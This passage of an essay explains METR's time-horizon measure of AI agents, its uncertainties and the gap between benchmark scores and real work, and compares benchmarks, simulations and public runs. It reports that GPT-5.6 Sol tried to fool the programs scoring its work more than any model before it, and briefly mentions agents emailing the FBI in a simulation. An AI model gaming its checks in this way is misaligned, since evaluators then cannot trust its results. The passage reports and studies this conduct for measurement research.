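A time horizon is not the time an agent can run without help. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, usually by paying several people to try it and averaging the successful times. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the agent's time horizon, the chance of success has the form

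*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *k* sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. For example, suppose that an agent has a horizon of five hours and *k* is 1. It would succeed on 20% of the tasks that take a person 20 hours, and on 80% of those that take 75 minutes. METR also reports this shorter length, the 80% horizon.

An agent with a five-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person five hours in much less time. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. On the Pokémon stream, Claude was slower than people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's second run lasted roughly 140 hours without completing a game that takes a person about 26 hours. An agent may run for a long time because it is persistent, slow or lost, and counting its hours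 or steps doesn't show which.

The measured horizons have grown quickly:

| Model | Published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 or 270 hours, depending on how METR treats cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | November 2026 | About a working week |

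Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the latest figure and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The numbers in the table are consistent, since eleven months at that rate would multiply Opus 4.5's five hours by a little over eight, to about 42 hours.

The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. Opus 4.6's horizon could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra, because the suite had few tasks hard enough for it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

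The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

GPT-5.6 Sol has two figures because its result depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating attempts. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. When a program decides whether an agent has succeeded, the agent can try to fool the program. Public runs mostly avoid this problem. An agent on a Pokémon stream, for example, has no score to tamper with, and thousands of people are watching.

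### Work that a program can't mark

METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. The instructions are clear, a program can check the results, and the tasks require no knowledge of a company's history. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents a new METR suite intended to cover more of what benchmarks miss. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the suite adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

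Models are improving at this kind of work too. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But METR has only a few judgement tasks, so it can't yet estimate how fast models are improving at them. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are also estimates. Benchmarks get harder to score as their tasks become more like a real job, which is also why nobody can score a public run precisely.

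AI companies' own records show a large gap between benchmark results and real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents do in the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex programming tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models. If OpenAI measures task length roughly as METR does, its agents' 50% horizon on real research is about two to four hours. METR's figure for recent models, a working week, is 10 to 20 times as long.

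Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80% success, estimating that horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Faisal gives the adjusted internal horizons as 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The projections come from an index of several benchmarks rather than METR's own measurements of these models, and employees may give their agents some tasks that nobody could complete. The exact ratios are therefore doubtful, but a large gap would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

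This supports the idea behind the public runs better than the runs themselves do. Scores on checkable tasks overstate how well agents handle long, messy work, and the companies could show this by counting results from many ordinary tasks.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure messy work directly. It gives agents freelance projects that professionals were paid to do and counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. So agents are improving fast at messy work too, though they still fell short on more than half of the projects.

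The index evaluates a finished piece of work, so it would not show whether an agent remembers in March what it promised in January, or how it responds when a customer keeps asking for a discount. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is also consistent with its failing to meet Epoch's standard, since a freelancer can succeed by doing one task well, while an employee has to do many different tasks well.

A long simulation can test memory over time, and researchers can repeat it, but its customers do only what the designers allow. In the AutoVend simulation, for example, agents lost money by repeating bad orders, but no customer could talk them into one. Public runs have real people in them and usually happen once. The three methods can therefore establish different things:

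| | Scored benchmark | Repeated simulation | Public run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | METR's tasks, Remote Labor Index | Vending-Bench, AutoVend | Claude Plays Pokémon, Project Vend |
| Attempts | Many tasks, with six attempts at each in METR's suite | Usually three to five per model | Usually one per model |
| Which of two models is better | Yes, if both use the same harness | Yes, if the difference is large | Only if one gets much further in the same conditions |
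| How often a known failure happens | Yes, if it can happen within one task | Roughly | No |
| How long a failure lasts | No, because the attempt ends at a limit | Yes, up to the length of the simulation | Yes, unless someone steps in |
| Failures nobody had thought of | Few | Some, such as the emails to the FBI | Many, such as the onion contract |
| What caused a failure | Yes, by changing one thing and repeating the test | Yes, in the same way, at greater cost | Seldom, unless someone can replay the run |
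| How an agent will do in a real job | Only as far as the tasks resemble the job | Weak evidence, because the customers are simulated | Good evidence for that shop, weak evidence for others |
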